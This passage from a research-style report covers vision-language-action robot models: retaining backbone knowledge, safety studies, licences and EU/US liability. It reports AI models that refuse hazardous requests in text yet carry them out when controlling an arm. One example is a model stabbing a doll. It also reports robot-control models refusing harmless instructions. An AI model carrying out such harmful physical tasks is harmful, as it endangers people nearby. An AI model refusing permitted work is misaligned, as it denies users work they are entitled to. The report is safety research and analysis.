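The oldest remedy is co-training, in which developers mix ordinary image-and-text examples into the robot data so that training penalizes changes that break question answering. RT-2's developers did this, and the related RT-2-X outperformed OpenVLA on tasks that needed internet knowledge. Co-training has had mixed results in keeping models able to talk. Yu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data equally and still saw general scores collapse. π0.5 was also co-trained, but it scored 10.0 on TextVQA in *Actions as Language*, where MolmoAct, another co-trained model, scored 57.5. The two have different backbones, so the gap may not come from their training recipes. The π0.5 tested there also succeeded on 88% to 96% of LIBERO tasks, which suggests that somebody had fine-tuned it further on robot data alone. If so, a user who adapts a co-trained model to a new arm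 may undo much of what co-training preserved.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for the cause in the design of π0. Its action expert starts from random weights. Training sends the error signal back through the expert into the backbone, so the backbone's weights shift to suit an untrained network.

Freezing the backbone would prevent this, but the frozen version scored 0% on Driess and colleagues' robot tasks, because the original model's picture of a scene lacks what a robot needs. Their recipe, which they call knowledge insulation, therefore gives the backbone a different signal to learn from. Write θ_b for the backbone's weights, θ_a for the expert's, and h for the values that the backbone computes and the expert uses. The training minimises

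L = L_text(θ_b) + L_flow(θ_a, stop[h(θ_b)])

L_text is the usual next-token error on ordinary image-and-text examples and on the robot's movements written as FAST's compressed tokens. L_flow is the expert's error on the same movements written as continuous numbers. The stop operation leaves h unchanged when the model computes an output but treats it as a constant when training computes weight updates. The update to θ_b therefore omits the term (∂L_flow/∂h)(∂h/∂θ_b), which would carry the untrained expert's errors into the backbone. When the robot runs, only the fast expert produces movements.

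On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. The insulated model also followed instructions better than π0 when putting named items in a drawer in a room it had never seen. Its lead was less clear on the DROID arm, where it scored 0.55 against 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. It did worse than OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's longest tasks (85.8% against 94.5%), and Driess and colleagues report that it still sometimes ignores instructions. They inferred from the robot's behaviour that the model had kept its knowledge, and did not report scores on picture questions like those in the table, so the two kinds of evidence aren't directly comparable.

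*Actions as Language* rewrote robot movements as ordinary words and numbers and used LoRA to train Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on them. The model's TextVQA score fell only from 68.9 to 64.9. A version trained with special action tokens scored 64.2, so LoRA seems to be the main reason the model retained so much. Describing movements in words made more difference to how well the model used its knowledge. When asked to pick up the item above a picture of a cartoon character, the version trained on words succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts and the version with action tokens in 30%. The version trained on words is slow, taking about six seconds per chunk of movement, and cannot turn the gripper.

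Anyone who has both published models can also repair the damage afterward. Aissi and colleagues subtracted PaliGemma's weights from π0.5's, layer by layer, and split each difference into separate directions of change:

W_merged = W_PaliGemma + Σₖ αₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Here σₖ is the size of a direction, the vectors uₖ and vₖ define it, and αₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to keep. Setting every αₖ to 0 gives PaliGemma, and setting every αₖ to 1 gives π0.5. The team trained only these coefficients, rewarding both good captions and good movements. The merged model scored 48.7 on VQAv2 and 88% to 93% on the LIBERO tasks, close to PaliGemma and π0.5 respectively. Coarser mixing worked much less well. With a single coefficient per layer, robot success fell below 7%, and an equal average of PaliGemma and π0-FAST never completed a task. The merged model shows that one set of weights can hold both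 abilities, but not that π0.5 had kept the ability to answer questions, because the restored answers come from PaliGemma's weights.

### Whether robot models decline harmful instructions

A chat model refuses a request in writing, but OpenVLA and π0.5, as people use them on robots, output only movements. The nearest equivalent would be to stay still, and ordinary demonstrations contain no examples of a robot doing that to refuse a request.

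Some of these models also started with few refusals. Developers often publish a language model in a base version, which only continues text, and a chat version, which has learned to follow instructions and decline some of them. OpenVLA's language model comes from the base version of Llama 2. In *Prismatic VLMs* (2024), the only safety-related examples in the vision training were in its text-only portion, and removing that portion made models built on base versions respond worse to offensive prompts. Starting from a chat model helps only partly, because adding vision already weakens refusals. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), the unsafe-response rate on one test rose from 9.5% for the chat model Vicuna to 26.5% for LLaVA, the vision-language model built on it.

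In a refusal test, a clumsy robot policy looks safe because it fails at everything. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore paired each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same motion, such as inserting an object into a power socket or into an ordinary slot. They fine-tuned π0 on harmless demonstrations only and ran it on a real Franka arm, with 100 attempts per instruction, harmless stand-ins for the dangerous items and an operator at an emergency stop. The policy completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the harmful ones.

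The six-point gap is not evidence of caution. In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the harmful tasks but reached the point just before the harm in 61%, so many of its failures were execution errors near the end of the task. Across four models, more training on harmless tasks also raised success on the matching harmful tasks.

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, added a harmless or harmful reason to the instructions for five simulated kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks themselves. π0.5 completed the task in 97.1% of runs with a harmless reason. With a harmful reason, it completed 95.4% of runs when the reason was implied, 96.6% when it was stated and 95.4% when it was announced outright. OpenVLA-OFT completed none of its 560 runs with a reason attached, because it had never trained on instructions with an extra sentence.

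In the same study, Karne and Balaji trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to detect harmful instructions, and measured how often it scored a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one. Llama 2, Prismatic, Gemma and PaliGemma all scored near 1.00, where 0.50 is chance. For harm stated as fact, the score was 0.80 in OpenVLA-OFT and 0.83 in π0.5. The drop was largest for implied harm. This suggests that robot training weakens the distinction between harmful and harmless instructions without removing it. However, a classifier that only counted words also scored at least 0.97, so part of the original signal may have been vocabulary. Both robot models had also been fine-tuned on LIBERO, and the study can't separate the effects of that fine-tuning from those of robot training in general.

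A language model that controls a robot through a harness keeps its original weights, including the effects of its refusal training, but it usually doesn't refuse hazardous tasks. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven closed frontier models on five such tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, 25% when they wrote code for a simulated arm, and 19% when they saw camera images and moved the gripper themselves. On a real two-armed robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 attempts. Three of them were also tested commanding joint angles, and refused 41% of 252 attempts.

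Missing information explains only part of the drop in refusals. Given a list of the objects, models asked for a plan in text refused to put a power bank in water in 68 of 70 samples, while models controlling the arm with the same list never refused. In some transcripts from the real robot, the model misidentified the object, and in others it named the object correctly but drew no conclusion from it. In the 174 runs where models complied with the burner task, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised a doll and stabbed it anyway, though it had refused every time in text. The study covers only closed models, so the size of the drop in a released model is unknown.

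*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) suggests that the control loop affects whether a model refuses. GPT-6 Astra, controlling an SO-101 arm, refused none of 15 attempts at tasks such as putting a knife in a toy basket, and completed four. At each turn of the loop, the model was asked only for the next movement, and its only option to stop was meant for goals that could not be achieved. When Grover showed the same model the same opening images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless controls.

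All of these tests used plain or nearly plain requests. People who deliberately try to trick a robot's language model can make refusals even rarer.

### What developers can add

Asking Grover's question before the first movement requires the least computation of the safeguards, adding one call to the model. He tested it on recorded images, not in a running control loop, so it may miss hazards that appear partway through a task.

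The robot model itself can also be trained to refuse. Chen and colleagues trained on equal parts ordinary demonstrations and generated recordings in which the arm starts a harmful task, then returns to its resting position. Completion of harmful tasks on the real arm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed about the same (47.4%). In simulation, the model still completed 4% of harmful tasks, mostly where the harmful and harmless versions looked alike. Few developers have done this kind of training at scale. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the usual chat-model methods are hard to copy because they learn from many scored attempts, which are expensive on physical robots, and an unsafe attempt has physical consequences.

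A separate program can screen instructions or scenes instead. Karne and Balaji tested three text filters built for chat, which caught 92% to 98% of the bluntly harmful instructions but at most 6% of those that only implied harm. Human readers recognised the intent in 82% of the instructions that implied harm. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a judge that could halt the arm. It caught 83% of harmful tasks and wrongly stopped 14% of harmless ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the tasks that involved destroying valuable property.

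In Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, a model reads a situation and an instruction and answers whether the instruction is undesirable. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built the benchmark partly from hospital injury reports and partly from photographs of real robot scenes, to which an image generator added hazards. They also had models write rules for robots, which they call constitutions, and the best set brought agreement with the reference labels to 84.3%. ASIMOV tests only the model's judgement, so a model can pass it and still control an arm that carries out an undesirable instruction.

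Screening can also stop harmless work. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), 72 language models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. Models that refused more harmless instructions were not noticeably safer across the full set, but they were within the Claude and Gemini families.

The harness in Grover's test enforced limits on speed and position, which apply whatever the instruction is. These limits reduce the damage from a collision, but they don't stop the arm from slowly and accurately placing a knife in a toy basket.

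### What the release tests covered

Google's model card for PaliGemma is a short document that describes the model and its tests. Google's *Model page* describes filtering the training data for sensitive personal information and for content quality and safety. According to the copy of the card on Hugging Face, several internal teams tested the model against Google's content policies, and people evaluated it on prompts about child safety, content safety and representational harms, such as demeaning stereotypes. These categories concern what the model writes, and none of them involves a robot.

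There is less documented safety testing for OpenVLA. Prismatic's developers probed their models with offensive and toxic prompts, which again tested only text. OpenVLA's developers then gave the model control of a robot arm. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, has an entry for OpenVLA, and its compilers found no safety evaluations by the developers, no outside testing for harmful behaviour, no guardrails and no safety policy. The omission is easier to understand because the developers were academics releasing a research model that often failed, but they published no test of whether the model would use its new physical ability harmfully. Chen and colleagues included OpenVLA-OFT in HazardArena nearly two years after OpenVLA came out.

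Google had less excuse than Meta for overlooking robots. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, the same month as Google DeepMind's RT-2, so Meta had no published VLA to learn from. Google released PaliGemma in 2024, after Google DeepMind had shown with RT-2 how to turn a vision-language model into a robot policy.

### Whether the retrofit adds a risk those tests missed

Robot policies trained from random weights are far worse at picking out a named object, so the published model supplies part of what makes a harmful instruction executable, but its safeguards do not carry over to the robot policy. Content tests are also poor predictors of behaviour on a robot, as the fall from 73% to 19% in Sun and colleagues' study shows.

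A robot policy's movements come mostly from robot data. PaliGemma cannot control a robot by itself, so testing it for robot control in 2024 would have required first building π0, the policy based on it. Robot training also removes knowledge, which makes the resulting policy a poorer source of dangerous ideas than the text model. Every harm in these studies requires a robot within reach of the victim and a dangerous object beside the robot. A person in the same place could usually cause the same harm by hand, faster and more reliably than a policy that fails most unfamiliar tasks.

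For VLAs, the second argument is currently stronger. Turning a language model into a robot policy adds a risk that the content tests could not have measured, but the risk is small while the policies are unreliable, and the natural time to test for it is when the robot model is released. Chen and colleagues' paired tasks make such testing practical in simulation. Refusal training at that stage appears to be effective and to need few resources, though nobody in these studies checked whether its effect lasts after a user fine-tunes the model on ordinary demonstrations.

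The first argument is stronger for language models that control robots through a harness. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next can direct an arm with its published weights unchanged, so no later developer has to train it further before it is used on a robot. Its developer could test it in a public harness, with a simulated arm and a set of hazardous instructions, before publishing the weights.

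## Licences and use policies that reach robots

A developer can also use a published model's licence to try to limit what people do with it, including by forbidding uses that the model would carry out. A robot that runs on an open model can come with three sets of terms: the backbone's licence, the robot model's licence, and the customer's purchase contract for the robot.

### How conditions pass down the chain

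A developer that modifies someone else's model can license only its own changes. It can usually add conditions, but it can't remove the ones that came with the original. For example, NVIDIA built *Cosmos-Reason2* from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B, which anyone may use for almost anything under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. NVIDIA asks people who download its version to accept an NVIDIA agreement. Robot builders who start from Alibaba's original don't have to accept that agreement.

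Licences also differ in how they bind the next user. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, a company that passes on a model derived from Llama 2 must include a copy of the agreement. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* go further and require a company that passes on a model derived from Gemma to include Google's use restrictions in its own contract as an enforceable provision.

A company that sells a warehouse robot running a fine-tuned π0.5 has to include Google's use restrictions in the sales contract. The backbone of π0.5 is Google's PaliGemma, and Google's terms treat the fine-tuned model as a derivative of Gemma. The requirement holds even if the model stays on the company's own servers, because Google counts remote access as distribution. The terms also apply to closed products, including Physical Intelligence's unreleased 0.6 models, which use Gemma 3.

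A customer who receives Llama 2 inside a finished product is exempt from only one clause of its licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence from Meta. Meta wrote the other terms, including the use policy, to apply to the customer as well. A court might not enforce those terms against a buyer who never saw them.

### What the terms allow a robot to do

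These are the main terms robot builders face in December 2026. Each still applies to the models released under it.

| Terms | Date | Limits that bear on physical control | Robot models or backbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 licence and use policy | July 2023 | No military use, illegal weapons, critical infrastructure or heavy machinery | OpenVLA |
| Gemma terms | Modified 1 April 2026 | No crime; no tracking of people without consent | π0, π0.5 |
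| Apache 2.0 | 2004 | None | Praxis-1, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 |
| NVIDIA Open Model License | 24 October 2025 | No unlawful use; no removal of safeguards without a similar replacement | GR00T, on NVIDIA's overview page |
| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | 2 April 2026 | None beyond export and sanctions law | GR00T N1.7 |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | 2026 | None | Cosmos 3 |

Of these licences and use policies, only Meta's mention machines. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids activities that risk death or injury, including "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". It also requires developers to tell end users about known dangers of their system. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* keeps the machinery wording.

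Meta explains in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that an electricity supplier may not use Llama to manage a city's grid but may use it for unrelated work. The use policy does not define "heavy machinery". The term surely covers an excavator and not a hobby arm, but a factory arm that lifts car doors is a borderline case.

Since Llama 3.2, Meta has also withheld rights to its multimodal models from companies based in the EU. A robotics firm in Munich could not build a VLA on Llama 4, but an American firm could build one and sell the robot in Munich.

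Meta dropped all of these limits for its newest open model, Muse Glimmer, which it released under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The model has 30 billion parameters and accepts images, so it could serve as a robot backbone.

The 21 February 2024 version of Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* mostly concerns what a model writes. It forbids helping with any crime and generating content that incites violence, but it doesn't mention machinery, weapons or armed forces. Its ban on tracking people without their consent could apply to a robot with cameras.

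Google switched to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4, arguing in *Gemma 4* (2026) that developers should not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". The older terms still cover earlier models, so they apply to π0.5 but would not apply to a robot model built on Gemma 4.

**Qwen.** Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models, including Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL, under Apache 2.0. Exceptions include the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which Alibaba limited to non-commercial research.

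NVIDIA has changed its terms several times, and two of its licences have nearly the same name. Under the Open Model License of October 2025, a user's rights end automatically if the user disables or weakens a safeguard in the model without replacing it with a similar one. Users must also comply with NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* terms, which forbid unlawful uses such as illegal surveillance.

Most VLAs have no safeguards to remove. But if a developer added refusal training of the kind Chen and colleagues tested, a customer whose ordinary fine-tuning erased the refusals might lose the licence without knowing it.

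The Open Model Agreement that NVIDIA (2026) issued in April omits the safeguard clause and the ethics terms, and the rights it grants are irrevocable. It covers NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), a July version of the GR00T robot model, but NVIDIA's overview page for its open models still lists the older licence for GR00T.

The Linux Foundation reports that NVIDIA will release future GR00T models under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence that the foundation wrote for AI models. GR00T 2 should be the first release to show whether NVIDIA does so. Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, reported on 18 November that the weights would be released in December and that NVIDIA had not yet named a licence.

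### OpenVLA's two licences

OpenVLA's model card on Hugging Face lists the licence as MIT, a permissive licence with no limits on use. On GitHub, however, OpenVLA's developers release their code under MIT but say that Meta's Llama licence still covers the weights, because they built the model on Llama 2.

The MIT label appears in more places than the GitHub note. A team member reworded the licence sentence on OpenVLA's model card but kept the claim about the weights, and a user's copy on Hugging Face repeats it. The AI Agent Index entry for *OpenVLA* lists "None" under customer and usage restrictions, although that field may refer only to checks on customers.

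The GitHub statement is the better guide. The team can license its own work as it likes, but it received Llama 2 on Meta's conditions and cannot waive them for others. Anyone who uses the weights should therefore assume that Meta's licence and use policy apply, including the ban on operating heavy machinery, while the MIT licence covers the code.

The Llama 2 licence forbids using the model's output to improve other large language models, and Meta's FAQ extends this to any other AI model. On that reading, someone who recorded an arm controlled by OpenVLA, which is built on Llama 2, could not use the recordings to train a robot model built on Qwen.

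A user could argue that Meta's use policy does not apply to OpenVLA. The Llama 2 licence distinguishes "Llama Materials" from "derivative works", and the clause that imposes the policy mentions only the first. Training on robot data changed every weight in Llama 2, so OpenVLA could be classed as a derivative work. Google avoided this gap by naming derivatives throughout the Gemma terms.

A second problem is that people who download OpenVLA may never have accepted the Llama 2 licence. To download Llama 2 from Hugging Face, users must log in, give Meta their contact details and accept the licence. OpenVLA's sample code downloads the model's weights in a single call with no such step. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, Meta would have to rely on the licence as a contract with people who may never have seen it.

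Praxis-1 avoids these questions because Runway built it from its own video model and released it under Apache 2.0. The release includes the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning them, and the licence allows commercial use. A company that sells a robot with Praxis-1 inside has to include the licence, keep the notices and mark any files it changed. The licence also allows use on an excavator or an armed vehicle, so only the law would restrict those uses.

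### Robot makers' pledges and sales terms

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their mobile robots or the software behind them, not to help others do so, and to review customers' intended uses when possible. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and policing.

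The letter does not cover tabletop arms, and none of the developers of the open robot models compared earlier in this report signed it. It is a public promise by the makers, so it does not bind their customers. A maker needs terms of sale to do that. Boston Dynamics forbids buyers of Spot, its four-legged robot, from using it to harm or intimidate people or animals, and has said that it will stop updating and repairing a robot if the owner breaks this rule. Unitree's product pages describe its humanoids as civilian robots and only ask users not to make dangerous modifications.

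A robot maker has more leverage over users than a model's publisher does, because its customers come back for spare parts and software updates. The maker loses that leverage when the robot's design is open, as with the SO-101.

### Who would notice a breach

Meta states in its FAQ that it has no access to the inputs or outputs of downloaded models. It relies on people to report violations, and the Llama 2 policy gives an e-mail address for doing so. The people most likely to see a robot put to a forbidden use are employees, customers and bystanders, who can rarely tell which model it runs. Figure has never named the open-weight model in Helix, so outsiders don't know whose terms apply.

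The best-known breach involved text rather than robots. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence-analysis tool on an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised, but the researchers had already described the tool in public papers, where journalists found it. Most people breaking a licence would not publish what they did. There is no publicly known case of Meta or Google ending a licence because of what someone did with a robot.

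Even when a developer learns of a breach, its main contractual remedy is to end the licence, which requires the user to delete the model. In the Gemma terms, Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but a weights file on a user's own computer runs without contacting Google. A developer could sue an identifiable company or ask a hosting site to remove a copy. Meta tried takedown requests in 2023, when the first LLaMA, meant for approved researchers, leaked online, but copies kept circulating.

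### Whether use restrictions are worth having

Supporters of use restrictions can point out that most robots belong to companies, which have lawyers. A developer working on industrial robots asked NVIDIA, in a question titled *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, whether the licence on the GR00T weights allowed commercial use. NVIDIA later licensed GR00T N1.7 for production use, and said in its *EARLY ACCESS* announcement that this "removes the licensing barrier" to deployment. Terms can therefore hold back a firm that wants to comply with them. They also give a model developer grounds to act against a company that doesn't comply, and let the model developer make exceptions. For example, soon after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and contractors, as described in TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model*.

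A use policy can also shape the model itself. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) observes that many developers train their models to refuse what their policies forbid. Meta said it trained the Llama 2 chat model to avoid risks involving crime, hateful or harmful content, and unqualified advice. Its use policy also has a rule on heavy machinery, but Meta did not list machinery among those training risks and left that rule to the contract.

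Opponents of use restrictions argue that the burden falls on people who were never a danger. A firm that wants to use OpenVLA on a truck-loading robot has to notice that the MIT label is incomplete, find the Llama 2 policy, decide whether its robot counts as heavy machinery, and perhaps write to Meta, which considers requests case by case. Somebody who plans to hurt people with the same robot can ignore these steps. The Linux Foundation objects to licences that exclude groups of users or kinds of use in *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025).

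The industry has largely moved to the opponents' side. *For Approval*, the August 2026 request for the Open Source Initiative to approve OpenMDW-1.1, lists 19 NVIDIA models that already use it. The shift also weakens the remaining restrictions, because a company that finds the heavy-machinery clause inconvenient can switch to Qwen3-VL or Gemma 4. It gives up little, since the choice among backbones of this size has had only a modest effect on how well a robot works.

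## Who is legally responsible when such a robot causes harm

A person injured by a robot has usually agreed to none of these licences, so a claim for compensation rests on liability law. Suppose a company sells a countertop robot that cooks pasta under its own brand. The company fine-tuned an open robot model on recordings of the robot's arm, and another group had built that model on a third firm's open language model. A customer reaches for the salt while the robot is draining a pot. The robot's policy predicts half a second of movement at a time, so the arm keeps pouring and scalds the customer's hand.

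The customer could try to sue the robot company, the developers of either model, the maker of the arm if that is a separate firm, or whoever imported or sold the robot. The robot company is the obvious defendant everywhere. It is much less settled whether the model developers would owe any of the damages.

### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the law. The old rules still apply to a robot that reached the market earlier, even if the accident happens years later.

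The customer has to prove the injury, a defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A robot that often ruins the pasta is not defective, but one that keeps pouring when someone's hand is underneath may be. Courts have to consider how people can be expected to behave, including children and distracted adults, and a warning in the manual does not make an otherwise defective product safe. The company also cannot defend itself by arguing that its controller is unpredictable. Under the recitals, which explain how to read the law, a manufacturer is liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

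The customer can claim medical costs, lost income and damage to personal belongings, but not the price of the robot. Under these rules, a restaurant cook scalded by the robot could claim, but the owner could not claim for a ruined counter used only for business. National law cannot cap the total compensation.

### Are the model developers manufacturers too?

The directive counts software as a product, which was previously unclear, whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the customer can seek the full amount from either. Both model developers appear to have supplied a component.

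The largest obstacle to suing a robot model's developers is an exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository does not by itself count as commercial activity. If the model came from a university group, as OpenVLA largely did, its developers are probably exempt, and the robot company is liable for the model's defects.

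A free release by a large company is harder to classify. Supplying a product at no charge can still be commercial under the directive. So can supplying software in return for personal data, if the supplier uses the data for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. The classification of Llama 2 could therefore depend on how Meta uses the contact details of people who download it. The restrictions in Llama's licence, unlike the terms of Apache 2.0, could also be a problem, because the recitals describe open-source software as software that anyone is free to run and modify.

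It is also uncertain whether weights are software. The directive covers AI systems but excludes information, such as the contents of media files and bare source code. Weights do nothing until a program loads them, and a court could classify them as either software or information.

Older models may not be covered because of when they were released. π0.5 has been downloadable since 2025, but no court has decided whether a developer places a file on the market once, when it first uploads it, or again with each download.

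Even if the language model's developer counts as a manufacturer, it has good defences. It can argue that the defect did not exist when it published the model, or that the defect came from the design of the finished robot. It can also point out that somebody else turned a text model into a robot controller. Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes a manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

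- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Llama 2, a text model released before VLAs were common, probably meets both conditions. A vision-language model that its developer advertises for robotics in 2026 might not meet the first, because the developer would have foreseen the change.

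The robot model's developer is more exposed to liability if its release was commercial. The developer published a program for moving robot arms, and the robot company's fine-tuning did not change that purpose. Its best defense is probably that the robot company chose to put the arm next to boiling water without a sensor to stop the arm.

The robot company could also argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Published tests of robot policies in changed scenes and on harmful tasks make this defence hard to argue.

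### How the customer would prove a defect

Nobody can find a defect by inspecting the robot's billions of weights, but the European Union's liability directive makes it easier for the customer to prove one. Once the customer has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective.

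The same presumption applies if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned. An example in the recitals is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A robot that throws a pot across the kitchen is a similar case. A robot that keeps pouring when someone's hand is in the way is a less obvious one, and the company would say that it worked as designed.

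If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the injury. The recitals give machine learning as a source of such complexity, and under them the customer need not explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut all of these presumptions, and the court can reduce the award if the customer was also at fault.

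Contract terms do not limit what the customer receives, so the "as is" disclaimers in open-source licences do not affect the customer's claim. They may still matter if the robot company later tries to recover some of the money from a model developer. The directive expressly allows a small software firm to agree with the robot company that the firm will not have to reimburse it. It is unclear whether a standard licence disclaimer would similarly protect a firm of Google's size.

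### Machinery law treats homes and restaurants differently

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets the safety rules for a robot sold to restaurants. The company that markets the robot under its own name must comply with them. A breach of safety rules doesn't itself entitle anyone to compensation, but if a customer sues, it can lead the court to presume that the robot was defective.

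Several of the requirements apply closely to the scalding. A machine must not drop or eject a piece it is holding, and its manufacturer must take steps to eliminate the risk of injury from hot materials. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour that works with some autonomy must keep to its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Its safety software must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data for a year. Under the regulation, the data is only for showing compliance to the authorities, so a company might resist giving it to an injured customer.

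The strictest procedure, which involves an outside testing body, applies when a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, meaning one that prevents or reduces a risk. A learned detector that stops the arm when a hand appears performs such a function, unlike a VLA that pours water. A company can therefore avoid the outside test by replacing the learned detector with a conventional sensor.

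The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also those whose parameters changed only during training. Most fine-tuned VLAs have weights that stay fixed once the robot is sold, so on the narrower reading, the rules on movement space and recorded decisions would not apply to them.

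A home robot may fall outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. The same arm could therefore be exempt in a flat but covered in a café. It is an open question whether a general-purpose arm that cooks and folds towels is a "household appliance".

The regulation also affects who is responsible after a robot is modified. Suppose a restaurant chain retrains its robots on its own recipes. The chain would become their manufacturer only if the retraining were a substantial modification. For machinery, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates or increases a danger, and it requires certain new protective measures, such as guards that involve changes to the safety controls. Retraining that leaves the existing guards adequate would not meet this test.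 The robot company could still argue that the retraining, which it did not control, introduced the defect.

A company is in a stronger legal position if a buyer at home replaces the robot's controller with a downloaded one. Under the liability directive, a manufacturer does not consent to a third party's software merely because its product can run it. The manufacturer is still responsible for updates it supplies, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety when these are within its control.

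### What is left of the AI Act's duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems and would have applied those duties directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a group of products that only a few of the Act's articles cover. The European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

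Article 25, the part of the Act that deals with the supply chain, is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over. It is the part that would have mattered most for a robot built from other people's models. Its main rules are:

- **Who is the provider.** A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.
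- **What the earlier provider owes.** The original provider must share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.
- **What suppliers owe.** A firm that supplies a model or component must agree in writing what information and help it will give. Open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not, even if their licence is open.

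The July amendment introduced fines for breaching the duties to cooperate and to conclude such agreements. But a restaurant robot is machinery, so the developers of the models inside it probably have no duties to the robot company under Article 25.

The Act can still apply directly to a home robot that is not machinery, but only if the robot is high-risk. A controller whose failure would endanger people counts as a safety component. The product must also need an outside assessment under one of the listed product laws, and since July an assessment required only because of radio interference does not count. An electric countertop robot with Wi-Fi would therefore probably not be high-risk, but one built into a gas cooker might be. According to the law firm William Fry, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a program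 that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component because its failure could cause a fire or an explosion.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, so they would not apply to a kitchen robot sold in 2027. The Act exempts AI systems released under open-source licences unless they are high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and an open release removes some of the paperwork unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

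### The United States

Product liability in the US is mostly state law. Most states hold commercial sellers strictly liable for defective products, although a few, including Virginia and North Carolina, require proof of negligence or a broken warranty. In a dispute over design, many courts want evidence that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. The customer would probably point to a cheap sensor that stops the arm when a hand comes near. The robot is a physical product, so the company cannot avoid the claim by blaming the software.

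Courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, when deciding whether a component supplier is liable. A supplier is liable if the component was itself defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in fitting it into a product and this made the product defective. A firm that publishes a language model and has no contact with the robot company has not participated, but a developer that helps a customer adapt its model, as Runway did with Noble Machines, would have a weaker defence.

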